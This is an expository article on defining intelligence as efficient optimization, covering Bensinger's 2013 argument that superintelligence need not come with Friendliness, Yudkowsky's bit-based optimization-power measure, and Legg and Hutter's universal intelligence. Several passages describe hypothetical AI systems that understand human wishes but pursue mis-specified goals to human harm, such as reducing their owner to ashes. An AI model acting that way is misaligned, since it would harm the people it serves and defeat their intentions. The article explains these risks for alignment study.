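# Intelligence defined as efficient optimization, and the argument that superintelligence does not require a theory of Friendliness

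## The definition and the dispute that produced it

Writers on the risks of advanced AI often define intelligence by what a system can bring about, regardless of what goes on inside it. In 2013, Rob Bensinger wrote on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence, that an intelligent thing is disposed to "efficiently convert a wide variety of circumstances into some set of specific complex events". He used this definition to argue that people might build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human across nearly all domains, without first learning how to make it safe.

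In this literature, an AI is Friendly if its goals would be good for humans even when it pursues them with great ability. Ability matters because people can switch off a weak machine with slightly wrong goals, but they may not be able to switch off a very strong one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word for a benevolent AI and described the design features he thought it would need. A theory of Friendliness is knowledge exact enough to build an AI that is Friendly and stays Friendly. Bensinger, who called it "Friendliness Theory", took it for granted in 2013 that nobody had one.

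### Knowing and caring

The definition appeared among the almost five hundred comments on "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a post Bensinger published on 6 September 2013. He wrote the post against a line of reasoning that makes Friendliness look easy. According to this reasoning, a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would have to understand a great deal about the world, including what people mean when they speak, so its makers need only tell it to be Friendly. If it understands the request, it will be Friendly, and if it can't understand such a plain request, it is too stupid to hurt anyone.

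As an example, Bensinger quoted Richard Loosemore, a critic of the usual disaster scenarios, who had written that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everybody on a dopamine drip would also fail to grasp things like which end of a weapon to point at an enemy. Loosemore replied under the post that Bensinger had his argument slightly wrong, and that he had never claimed a machine too dumb to understand an order is too dumb to be dangerous. He objected that people imagine an AI that reasons absurdly about human happiness and brilliantly about everything else, and said they should offer some proof that such an AI could exist.

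Bensinger tells the story of a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finds himself standing in a heap of ashes. The man looks for an explanation. Perhaps the machine was too stupid to understand him, or too weak to do as he asked, but then it was no superintelligence. Perhaps it hated him, but then somebody must have built the hatred in, and nobody did. Having ruled out all of these he concludes that the disaster could not have happened. What he has missed is that the machine may have understood the wish perfectly well and had no goal of granting it in the sense he intended. (LessWrong already had a genie story of this kind. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* a wish-granting device comes with a button for undoing any result its owner regrets, and a burning beam flattens the owner before he can press it, which by the device's own scoring is an excellent outcome.)

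"Knowing" and "caring" are shorthand here, and neither requires feelings. A machine knows whatever its model of the world represents accurately. What it cares about depends on its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the machine ranks higher. Bensinger grants that a superintelligence could have an excellent model of human values, perhaps better than any human's. But its utility function may give those values no weight. The machine would then use facts about what people want the same way it uses facts about chemistry, to predict the results of its possible actions.

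The danger Bensinger describes is that the machine follows the utility function in its code exactly, and the programmers wrote a function whose best outcome is one they would hate. The machine may later be able to simulate its programmers well enough to know that they would regret what they wrote, but this would not change what it does, because the function doesn't include their regret. The post's title is easy to misread as describing a machine that understands the goals it was given and then rebels against them, which is close to the opposite.

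### The seed and what it becomes

An obvious reply is to write the function so that it refers to what the programmers mean. If the AI must be clever enough to know what they mean, the argument goes, they can simply direct it to act on that knowledge. Bensinger discusses a version in which someone proposes to program the AI to make paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal, "in the way that I mean".

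Bensinger's answer depends on the order of events. Humans write the first program, called a seed AI, which then improves itself into something much more capable. When the programmers specify what the seed should value, no superintelligence exists yet to interpret their words or tell them what code to write. An instruction such as "once you are smart enough to understand Friendliness, become Friendly" has to be written as code, and that code can't assume the seed already knows what Friendliness is. So the programmers have to supply criteria by which the system will later recognise the right target. If the criteria are slightly wrong, the error persists, because the system uses those same criteria to decide which changes to itself are improvements. By the time it fully understands human values, it is already acting on its makers' imperfect understanding of them.

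He compares three routes that programmers might take:

- They could solve the problem of meaning in general, build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, and then tell it to satisfy human preferences.
- They could solve the problem of preference in general, and program the AI to find out what humans prefer and satisfy that.
- They could work out human preferences themselves and write them in directly.

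Bensinger thinks stable preferences built by either of the last two routes would clearly yield a Friendly AI. He is less sure about the route through meaning, though it sounds easiest. "Meaning" may be thousands of separate problems with no common solution, or it may be impossible to solve without also solving preference. And a machine that understands an instruction can still have a lot of freedom in how it carries it out, since a responsible answer to a request depends on aims the speaker never stated. Bensinger claims that understanding language is neither a solved problem nor obviously the right one to solve, but he doesn't insist that preference is the better place to start.

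Bensinger argues that if somebody found the code that makes an AI care about its programmers' true intentions, so reliably that it keeps rewriting itself to fit them better, that person would have solved the theory of Friendliness. Any way around the problem would also be a solution to it.

The seed doesn't need any of this to grow. It has to be good at writing programs that are good at writing programs, but being good at programming doesn't make it good at moral philosophy. Humans have some skill at programming, and Bensinger suspected that most of them would unintentionally do great harm if given unlimited power. He therefore thought a powerful AI would probably arrive before a theory of Friendliness, partly because far more people were working on powerful AI.

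### Alexander Kruel's objections

Alexander Kruel, who commented as XiXiDu and wrote about AI risk on his own blog, doubted that humans would ever build the machine in the story. He called himself a layman and said he was trying to find out whether research was likely to produce the kind of AI Bensinger had in mind. As far as he could see, an AI's capabilities could not be separated from its goals. He asked how a chess computer could beat people at chess without the goal of checkmate. He argued that a machine needs a definite goal to judge which actions are useful and whether a change to itself is an improvement, so one with a hopelessly vague goal might not work at all.

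Kruel agreed that if such an AI is likely, and people fail to make it care about human values, then humanity will probably go extinct. But he disputed that such an AI is likely.

Bensinger restated this position in what he took to be its strongest form, which LessWrong writers call steel-manning. In his restatement Kruel has two main objections to funding research on Friendly AI:

1. Advanced intelligence is very complicated and difficult to make.
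2. Getting a machine to pursue any determinate goal at all is extraordinarily difficult.

If both are true, superintelligence will never arrive, or not in the foreseeable future, and there is little point in worrying about it now. The second objection is stronger than it may look. Everyone in the argument agreed that it is hard to give a machine *good* goals. On this reading, Kruel held that it is also hard to give a powerful general machine any stable goal, even making paperclips, so people who fail at Friendliness would probably end up with a machine that does little.

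Bensinger added that this was a charitable reconstruction. To him, Kruel's actual argument seemed to assume that inventing a superintelligence is tied to perfecting a theory of Friendliness, and he had not heard a consistent case for that connection. He had also asked Kruel to watch for when he switched between claiming that a superintelligence is too hard to make and claiming that one, once made, would probably be safe. Kruel replied that on his blog he had always used the first claim as one of his arguments for the second.

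### The definition and what Bensinger drew from it

Bensinger gave his definition in a reply to a commenter he addressed as Dave. He had been telling Dave that a system's goals are just the outcomes it tends to produce, whatever it may "have in mind", but he had also kept mentioning that intelligent systems model their surroundings. Dave couldn't see why modeling should matter if only outcomes count. Bensinger explained that this was a side branch of his argument with Kruel and that he had been trying to demystify two words, which he then defined.

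Intelligence is the disposition quoted at the beginning. A disposition concerns what a thing would do across many situations, including ones it never meets. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. A good cook can make a decent dinner from almost any set of ingredients. A vending machine also delivers food, but only when it is plugged in and stocked in one particular arrangement, so it has much less of the disposition.

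Goals, on the companion definition, are "the circumstances that occur more often when a given intelligence is around". To find a system's goals one compares how the world tends to go when the system is present with how it tends to go otherwise. The goal need not be written down anywhere in the machine. (The word "circumstances" changes its role between the two sentences. In the definition of intelligence it means the conditions a system starts from, and in the definition of goals it means the results.)

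Bensinger says that intelligence and goals are both general and disjunctive concepts. A disjunctive concept is one that can be satisfied in many different ways. "Getting across the river" is disjunctive, since a bridge, a boat or a strong swimmer will do, while "opening this combination lock without damaging it" is much less so. Bensinger says that Friendliness stands "in stark contrast" to intelligence and goals.

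He concluded that it will be difficult to argue that a superintelligence can't be made, and also difficult to argue that building for intelligence requires a good grasp of Friendliness. He meant the first as a reply to the position he had reconstructed for Kruel, and the second as a reply to the one he suspected Kruel really held.

He argued from a definition to keep the word "intelligence" from confusing the dispute. LessWrong writers call this method tabooing a word, after the party game in which players describe a thing without using its name. When two people disagree and suspect that a word is part of the problem, they stop using it and say what they mean in other terms. Bensinger thought the word "goal" was misleading Kruel by suggesting a complicated explicit object that a programmer must painstakingly code in. "Intelligence" has even more misleading associations, since it calls up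 human minds, with their experiences and their sense of what is reasonable. Without the word, the disputants can ask whether a machine could steer many different situations towards a narrow set of results, without first agreeing on whether it really thinks.

Elsewhere in the thread, Yudkowsky told Bensinger not to mistake Kruel and Loosemore for representative critics. Bensinger answered that he knew this, but found "ground-floor disputes" useful because they forced him to do without ideas that outsiders don't share and to argue for premises he had barely examined.

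Bensinger's definition leaves out both inner experience and modelling. He offered it "for present purposes", which were to predict what an AI would do to the world, so he left out the AI's inner experience. When Dave pressed him about modelling, he said that a system with no internal states tracking its surroundings could not in practice produce anything very unlikely across diverse environments, but he called this an empirical claim about our universe and not part of what "intelligent" means.

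He was also open about wanting to persuade. He wrote that seeing how simple an idea modelling is helps with "greasing the intuition pump" for the view that an explosive growth in machine intelligence is easy to achieve compared with Friendliness. (An intuition pump is Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment designed to bring out a particular intuition.) Dave replied that much of this seemed to be addressed to Kruel, whose views he did not share, and returned to the dispute over whether a goal is an effect on the world or a state inside the machine. By then Bensinger had already shown him long quotations from the 2008 posts by Yudkowsky that the outcome-based language came from.

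## Optimization processes and how their power is measured

The most relevant of those posts, from September and October 2008, rely on the term "optimization process", which means anything that pushes the future into a small set of the possible outcomes. The term covers a chess champion, a species adapting to its climate and an imaginary machine, without implying that all of them think.

### Three cases of one thing

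In *My Naturalistic Awakening* Yudkowsky recalls how he arrived at the idea. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because selection is blind and works only through real trials, whereas people can look ahead and test ideas in imagination. He believed he had stopped modelling AI on people, but he was still looking to the human brain for ideas. When Emil Gilliam asked whether he was staying too close to the human design, he replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for human engineers to create.

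The third case came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. Its plot needed something like an "outcome pump", a physical effect that reaches across time and leaves only a narrow set of outcomes possible. The wish-granting device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is an outcome pump. If the pump makes event C happen, it must also bring about B, which leads to C, and A, which leads to B, all without thinking or evolving.

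Yudkowsky had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, and a third example, the pump, made him look for what they had in common. He described all three as squeezing the future "into a narrow region of the possible".

AI researchers more often define intelligence as solving problems or achieving goals. Yudkowsky thought this seems equivalent to defining it as optimization only in hindsight, because goals are mental things. The word makes people imagine somebody who wants something, so they ask whether it is wise enough to judge between goals, whether it has the free will to choose a plan, and whether it will realise that its goals aren't what the programmers meant. These questions make little sense for an outcome pump. The last is close to the reasoning Bensinger attacked in 2013, which is much less persuasive when one pictures a pump instead of a servant.

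The commenter Roko objected that some minds, including his own, are not optimization processes of this kind. Yudkowsky answered that he did not regard humans as maximizers of expected utility either, and that not everything inside a mind proceeds by optimization. Under an earlier post, *Optimization*, a commenter pointed out that how good a car somebody can build depends on the society around him as well as on his own ability. Yudkowsky agreed that whatever does the steering may be spread out, which is why he spoke of processes and not just of optimizers. He said that a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science.

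### Predicting the result without the steps

Calling something a powerful optimizer might seem uninformative, since it doesn't tell anyone what the thing will do next. Yudkowsky addresses this worry in *Belief in Intelligence* by imagining a chess game between the champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would name whatever looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both.

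Yudkowsky believes that Kasparov is the better player, so he makes a prediction that could turn out false: the game will end in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov. There are a vast number of such positions, and Yudkowsky can't say which will come up. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on the group as a whole.

In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the streets. He doesn't even need to know which part of the city they set out from, whereas predicting where a planet will be normally means starting from where things are now and working forward.

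### The measure in bits

Yudkowsky turned this into a quantity, which he called optimization power. He sketched it in *Optimization* and gave the fuller account in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every possible outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can simply count them, so that each weighs the same.
2. Rank the outcomes from better to worse according to the system's preference ordering.
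3. Take the outcome that actually happened, add up the weights of all outcomes ranked at least as high (including that outcome itself), and divide by the total weight.
4. Take minus the logarithm, base 2, of this share.

If $p(y)$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to outcome $y$, the power shown by reaching outcome $x$ is

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

where the sum runs over every outcome ranked at least as high as $x$.

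Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes of equal weight and the system brings about the eighth best. Eight outcomes, or 1/128 of the total, are at least that good, and 128 is 2 to the seventh power, so the system has shown 7 bits of optimization power. The best outcome would have shown 10 bits, and the worst would have shown none, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. If the ranking and the result stay the same but the top eight outcomes together hold half of the total weight, the eighth-best outcome is worth 1 bit.

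Each additional bit therefore means a target half as large. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses the same logarithm to measure search effort. It describes a searcher who draws points at random until one lands in a target region. If the region holds 1/128 of the probability, the searcher needs 128 draws on average, and the measured effort is proportional to the logarithm of 128.

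The number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it into the right position picks one of two equally likely states, so it takes 1 bit of optimization. He uses the example to compare his measure with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Setting the switch removes one bit of disorder from something people care about, but under the laws of physics a bit of disorder must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that radiates into space and that nobody cares about. Yudkowsky says optimization would be impossible if people cared about every detail of the universe the way they care about the switch.

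### Where the weights come from

The weights can change the answer a great deal. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Compared with all the ways of arranging those atoms, the Corolla is an extremely rare result. Compared only with other running vehicles, it is much less remarkable, since some possible vehicles are faster or safer. Adding another 1,024 outcomes to the earlier example, all worse than the existing ones, also raises the score of the eighth-best outcome from 7 bits to 8, although the system has done nothing new.

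Yudkowsky thought that people have a low opinion of AI partly because of how they judge the probability of solutions. A solution that a human finds obvious also seems probable, so people give a machine almost no credit for reaching it, even if a chimpanzee would never have found it.

*Measuring Optimization Power* says that the weights should describe how likely each outcome would be without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 post that reviews several proposals, builds this into the definition by replacing counting with a default probability distribution, which represents what one expects if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. Two bits then means that the default chance of doing this well was one in four. This also explains the 1-bit result above, because a system that lands among the best eight outcomes hasn't made much difference if the world would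 have landed there half the time anyway.

The default is hard to work out. Say the friend's drive to the airport has ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and only one route gets there in time. A driver turning at random would succeed once in 59,049 attempts, so the friend shows nearly 16 bits of optimization. But the passenger doesn't believe his friend turns at random. He puts the chance of arriving in time at perhaps 99%, which gives about a hundredth of a bit. To get the larger figure, he has to ignore the fact that his friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else he knows about the friend, the car and the city. This is easy with a car and a driver, but it requires already knowing where the optimizer is, so the measure can't be used to find it.

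Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pressed this point. Garrett complained that to somebody who knows everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer. Alex Altair, who has been developing his own account of optimization, replied that Yudkowsky's figure measures how surprised one would be by the result if one believed that no optimizer was present. He said that one can ask this whatever one really believes, and that the figure was never meant as a definition. Another commenter objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that the default distribution has to reflect this, but working out what makes one task harder than another was close to what the measure itself was supposed to do. Altair's reply seems right about what Yudkowsky intended, but it does not answer this second complaint, because somebody still has to supply the default distribution from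 outside the theory.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had raised a different problem in a comment on *Optimization*. A tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be almost impossible to find if nothing guides the search. When a commenter made a similar point in October, Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring how improbable a result is, not how much effort it takes. He said that effort depends on who is searching, and that a mind far beyond the human level might find chess pointless because a simple program solves it.

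### Whose ranking

The measure also needs a preference ordering, which usually nobody has written down. Robin Hanson, an economist, warned in 2008 that without some limit on the preferences one may suppose, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". Roko, a commenter, offered a short program that alternates forever between outputting A and B as an example of something that is not a utility maximizer. Another commenter proposed a utility function that assigns 1 to alternating between A and B and 0 to everything else, which the program maximizes. Roko answered that he had meant functions that score states of the world, and that every agent is trivially a maximizer if functions may score whole histories.

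*Order-theoretic optimization* explains that an ordering must be transitive, so if A is below B and B is below C, A is below C. Yudkowsky notes that evolution can break this rule. One version of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and we can't describe a population as optimizing while it goes round this loop. Many consistent rankings remain, and to avoid reading preferences into everything, Yudkowsky asked whether the supposed preferences shorten the description of what happens.

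*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends, in nearly all cases, on a reference point that the observer picks arbitrarily. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

If they are right, a number of bits can be a fact about a system only in combination with a ranking of outcomes that somebody chose beforehand. Writing down "Kasparov wins" before a game is a prediction that may turn out to be wrong, but waiting for the final position and then announcing that Kasparov must have wanted it predicts nothing, because the same could be said of any position.

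### Luck, and how much better is better

The basic measure scores a single result, so a lucky result can score as high as a skilled one. Somebody who wins a lottery at odds of one in 16 million scores about 24 bits. In the example with 1,024 equally likely outcomes, a machine that picks at random scores 7 bits or more about once in every 128 attempts, and averages about 1.4 bits.

Yudkowsky treated a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer is at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If we knew in advance that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would reach 10 bits only once in 1,024 attempts. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the particular result is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one.

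One way to deal with luck is to score the action instead of the result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action as the average number of bits over all the outcomes it might lead to. Buying a lottery ticket then scores very little, since it nearly always loses. But averaging bits can reward bad gambles. For example, suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 9 and 10 to the system. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An action that tosses a coin between the worst and the best scores 0.79, although it is worth only 5 on average and the safe action is worth 9. The score reflects the order of the outcomes, but not that 9 is much closer to 10 than to 0.

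An obvious remedy is a utility function, which does record the size of the gaps. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that judging plans with uncertain results would require one. But the numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. In the standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, moving the zero point or changing the unit leaves the preferences the same, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature the same. A good measure of optimization should not be affected by such changes.

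*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries counting all utility from the worst outcome upwards, then taking the fraction of the utility expected by default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The result no longer depends on the zero point or the unit, but it does depend on which outcome is the worst, so adding an imaginary terrible outcome with no chance of happening changes every score. The post says that this can push the power arbitrarily low, but that doesn't follow from its description of the measure. In the example with 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best outcome scores 0.93 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome worth minus a million raises the score to 1.58 bits, which is what the plain ranking gives. The measure still fails, but for the slightly different reason that the imaginary outcome cancels the information about gaps it was meant to capture.

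The post also considers a construction by John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing a utility function is equivalent to minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code. This description length is a candidate measure of optimization power, but the post's algebra shows that one extra bit is equivalent to one extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the power.

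Such attempts run into trouble for a general reason. Suppose a measure doesn't depend on the choice of zero and unit for utility, goes up whenever expected utility goes up, and scores a gamble as the average of the scores of its outcomes. It then ranks all gambles exactly as expected utility does, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it can only be expected utility with a different zero and unit. Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging. His measure scores an action by the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would have done at least as well as the action did, so an action that changes the world greatly for a small gain gets a low score.

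Altair doubts that optimization needs utilities. He defines it as a system's state moving up an ordering. Natural selection does this without comparing gambles, and so does gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers in whatever direction reduces the error. A utility function becomes necessary for agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results. The research group Dovetail likewise defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory moves up a given state ordering, and treats agents as a special and more dangerous type. This definition avoids the problem with units but doesn't settle which ordering to use, and Altair grants that one can declare whatever path a system followed to be the ordering.

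Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) distinguishes optimization from luck without using a score. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a broad range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A lottery win doesn't qualify because it would not happen again under slightly different conditions. The friend driving to the airport meets the definition because he can still arrive if he starts from another part of town or finds a road closed. Flint's definition also fits Bensinger's phrase "a wide variety of circumstances" more closely than a count of bits does.

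In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure intelligence in living things, including those without brains, by the resources used to reach a result rather than by the result's improbability. They divide the resources a random walk would use to reach a target by those the organism uses, and take the base-10 logarithm. Suppose the target is the one-in-128 region described earlier, and the random walk amounts to independent draws. An organism that reaches it using the resources of one draw scores about 2.1, and one that uses as much as 64 draws scores 0.3. Yudkowsky's measure gives both 7 bits because they reach the same result.

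Hanson asked in 2008 what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain, and that he would explain in his next post what else intelligence requires.

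## Varied circumstances and efficient use of resources

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means that a system can steer events in many kinds of situation, and "efficient" means that it can do this without enormous resources. Bensinger's definition includes the same two conditions, in the words "a wide variety of circumstances" and "efficiently". Without them, "intelligence" would cover every optimization process, including a chess program and natural selection.

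### Bees, tigers and chess computers

A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches both can build a dam and give it a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky argues that the animals lack range. They may be very good at the one thing they do, and they don't obviously waste anything.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, also lacks range. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Yudkowsky adds that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes far less optimization than winning the game, but Deep Blue could not defend against it because it can model only chess.

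Yudkowsky discusses a tiger and an asteroid because people sometimes tell him that a tiger can still eat you, however clever you are. An asteroid could do much more damage than a tiger, but it doesn't steer. With enough warning, a can of black paint might be enough to deflect it by changing how its surface absorbs and gives off heat, and the asteroid won't paint its other side to get back on course. It therefore isn't an optimization process, and questions of range and efficiency don't apply to it. A tiger does steer, because it follows you if you run and waits underneath if you climb a tree, though a commenter suggested that tigers can climb trees too. But the tiger could never have learned to deal with you coming back with a tank or a piece of poisoned meat.

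Adam Ierymenko, another commenter, objected that people fall for poisoned meat too. Writing during the 2008 financial crisis, he gave the example of investors who had been buying opaque mortgage-backed securities. Yudkowsky answered that selling somebody a bad security is more like trying to outrun the tiger or punch it on the nose, because the victim can understand what is happening and fight back with the same abilities. The difference seems real, but it is a difference of degree, since many of the buyers did not understand what they had bought.

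Evolution works in varied circumstances but uses resources inefficiently. It produced both the bee and the beaver, and it can exploit any chain of cause and effect that starts with genes and ends in more descendants, but it needs millions of real trials. Yudkowsky quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon as saying that an hour of a graduate student's work can achieve things that a billion years of evolution could not. The student can dismiss a whole class of designs without building any of them.

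Yudkowsky concludes that evolution is the limiting case of design with zero intelligence. By his definition, though, evolution's intelligence is very small rather than zero, because it is a positive amount of optimization divided by a vast amount of resources. Ierymenko thought that evolution had become better at evolving, through sexual reproduction for example, and that it deserved to be called a very alien form of intelligence. The definition can't settle whether it does, because it sets no minimum level of efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet writes that companies, markets and evolution all fit the usual definitions of intelligence, and he suspects that people refuse to call them intelligent because they aren't human-like enough.

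### Why no system does well everywhere

"A wide variety of circumstances" can't mean all possible circumstances. Suppose a world produces three binary digits, and a system sees the first two and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. After any two opening digits, the third is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so every guessing rule is right in exactly four of the eight, whether it continues patterns or breaks them. The "No Free Lunch" theorems generalize this result to all optimization algorithms, which perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

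A system can beat chance only if it suits the kind of world it is in. Yudkowsky observes that the vast majority of possible universes are featureless baths of heat, where no mind could achieve anything. He describes the human domain as fairly simple processes in orderly, lawful universes. This is much broader than the savanna where people evolved, but still a tiny part of what is possible.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but no amount of fitness would help on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can fit flat shapes together well, solid shapes much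 less well, and four-dimensional shapes hardly at all.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

All systems score the same when every environment has equal weight, so a measure of range has to give some environments more weight than others. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their formal version, an environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The rewards, which can never add up to more than 1, determine what counts as success. In Yudkowsky's measure in bits, success depends instead on the system's own preference ordering.

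The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

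Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a polynomial that fits all four gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer, and the formula similarly favours agents that bet on simple patterns.

In an example with three environments, whose descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that gets 0.5 in each scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or 0.4375, so the specialist counts as more intelligent. If the lengths are reversed, so that the specialist's environment takes 3 bits to describe and the last one takes 1, the specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.4375. The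 generalist then counts as more intelligent, although both behave as before.

The formula therefore doesn't reward range as such, but a narrow system scores badly if its speciality takes a long program to describe and it earns little reward in the simple environments, which carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter think this is true of Deep Blue, which they rank below a very basic learning program. That program keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action in each situation, and nine times out of ten it takes the action that looks best. It can't learn to alternate between two actions when an environment rewards that, but a version that stores one more step of history can. Legg and Hutter are unsure how humans would score. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input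 from the human senses.

Adding up results from many environments also reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to each ten-dollar note in a row and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes he gives you the note, and if you say no he keeps it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. He does better in this environment, but he would lose money in the simpler and more heavily weighted one where the questioner never shoots.

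Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test, though they think one could estimate the score by testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The formula uses the language of a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the descriptions. Switching to another machine can lengthen the shortest description by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a switch could still change which of two agents scores higher, as reversing the lengths did above. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

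Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large unless the choice of machine is restricted. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run and that gets the highest possible score on whatever reference machine it uses. In one example environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If a different reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 on that machine, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

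AIXI's expectations also depend on a reference machine, and a bad choice can make it perform very badly. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI almost certain that it will never receive any reward again if it departs from some fixed way of behaving. As long as it keeps to that behaviour, it never sees evidence that the belief is false. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contrasts this with pure prediction, where switching machines changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. A system that predicts a sequence sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

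Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. We might accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary computer, and be imitated by it, using a short program. That rule would still admit the machine that makes AIXI expect hell if it disobeys, which needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, even if AIXI is to obey whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. The rule also requires us to have already chosen an ordinary machine to compare the others with, when it was meant to help us make that choice.

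Chollet thinks that we can measure intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, and that for now this has to be the range that matters to humans. In *What is Intelligence?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly suggests giving more weight to the goals and environments that concern us. Doing science would then count for more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

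This weakens Bensinger's argument very little. He was worried about what a machine might do on Earth, so what matters is how it performs in the circumstances that arise here. A system that already knows something about those circumstances has an advantage over one that is equally prepared for all circumstances. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's car system would be much safer, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

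### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought these should count against the system, because they are resources it uses. He suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Luke Muehlhauser imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. He could then achieve many more goals in many more environments, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent. Dividing optimization power by resources accounts for this, because the money increases both. The division also partly answers Hanson's question of what separates optimization power from wealth. MIRI argues that if two agents are equally able to get what they want, but one needs far more resources to do it, the other seems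 more intelligent.

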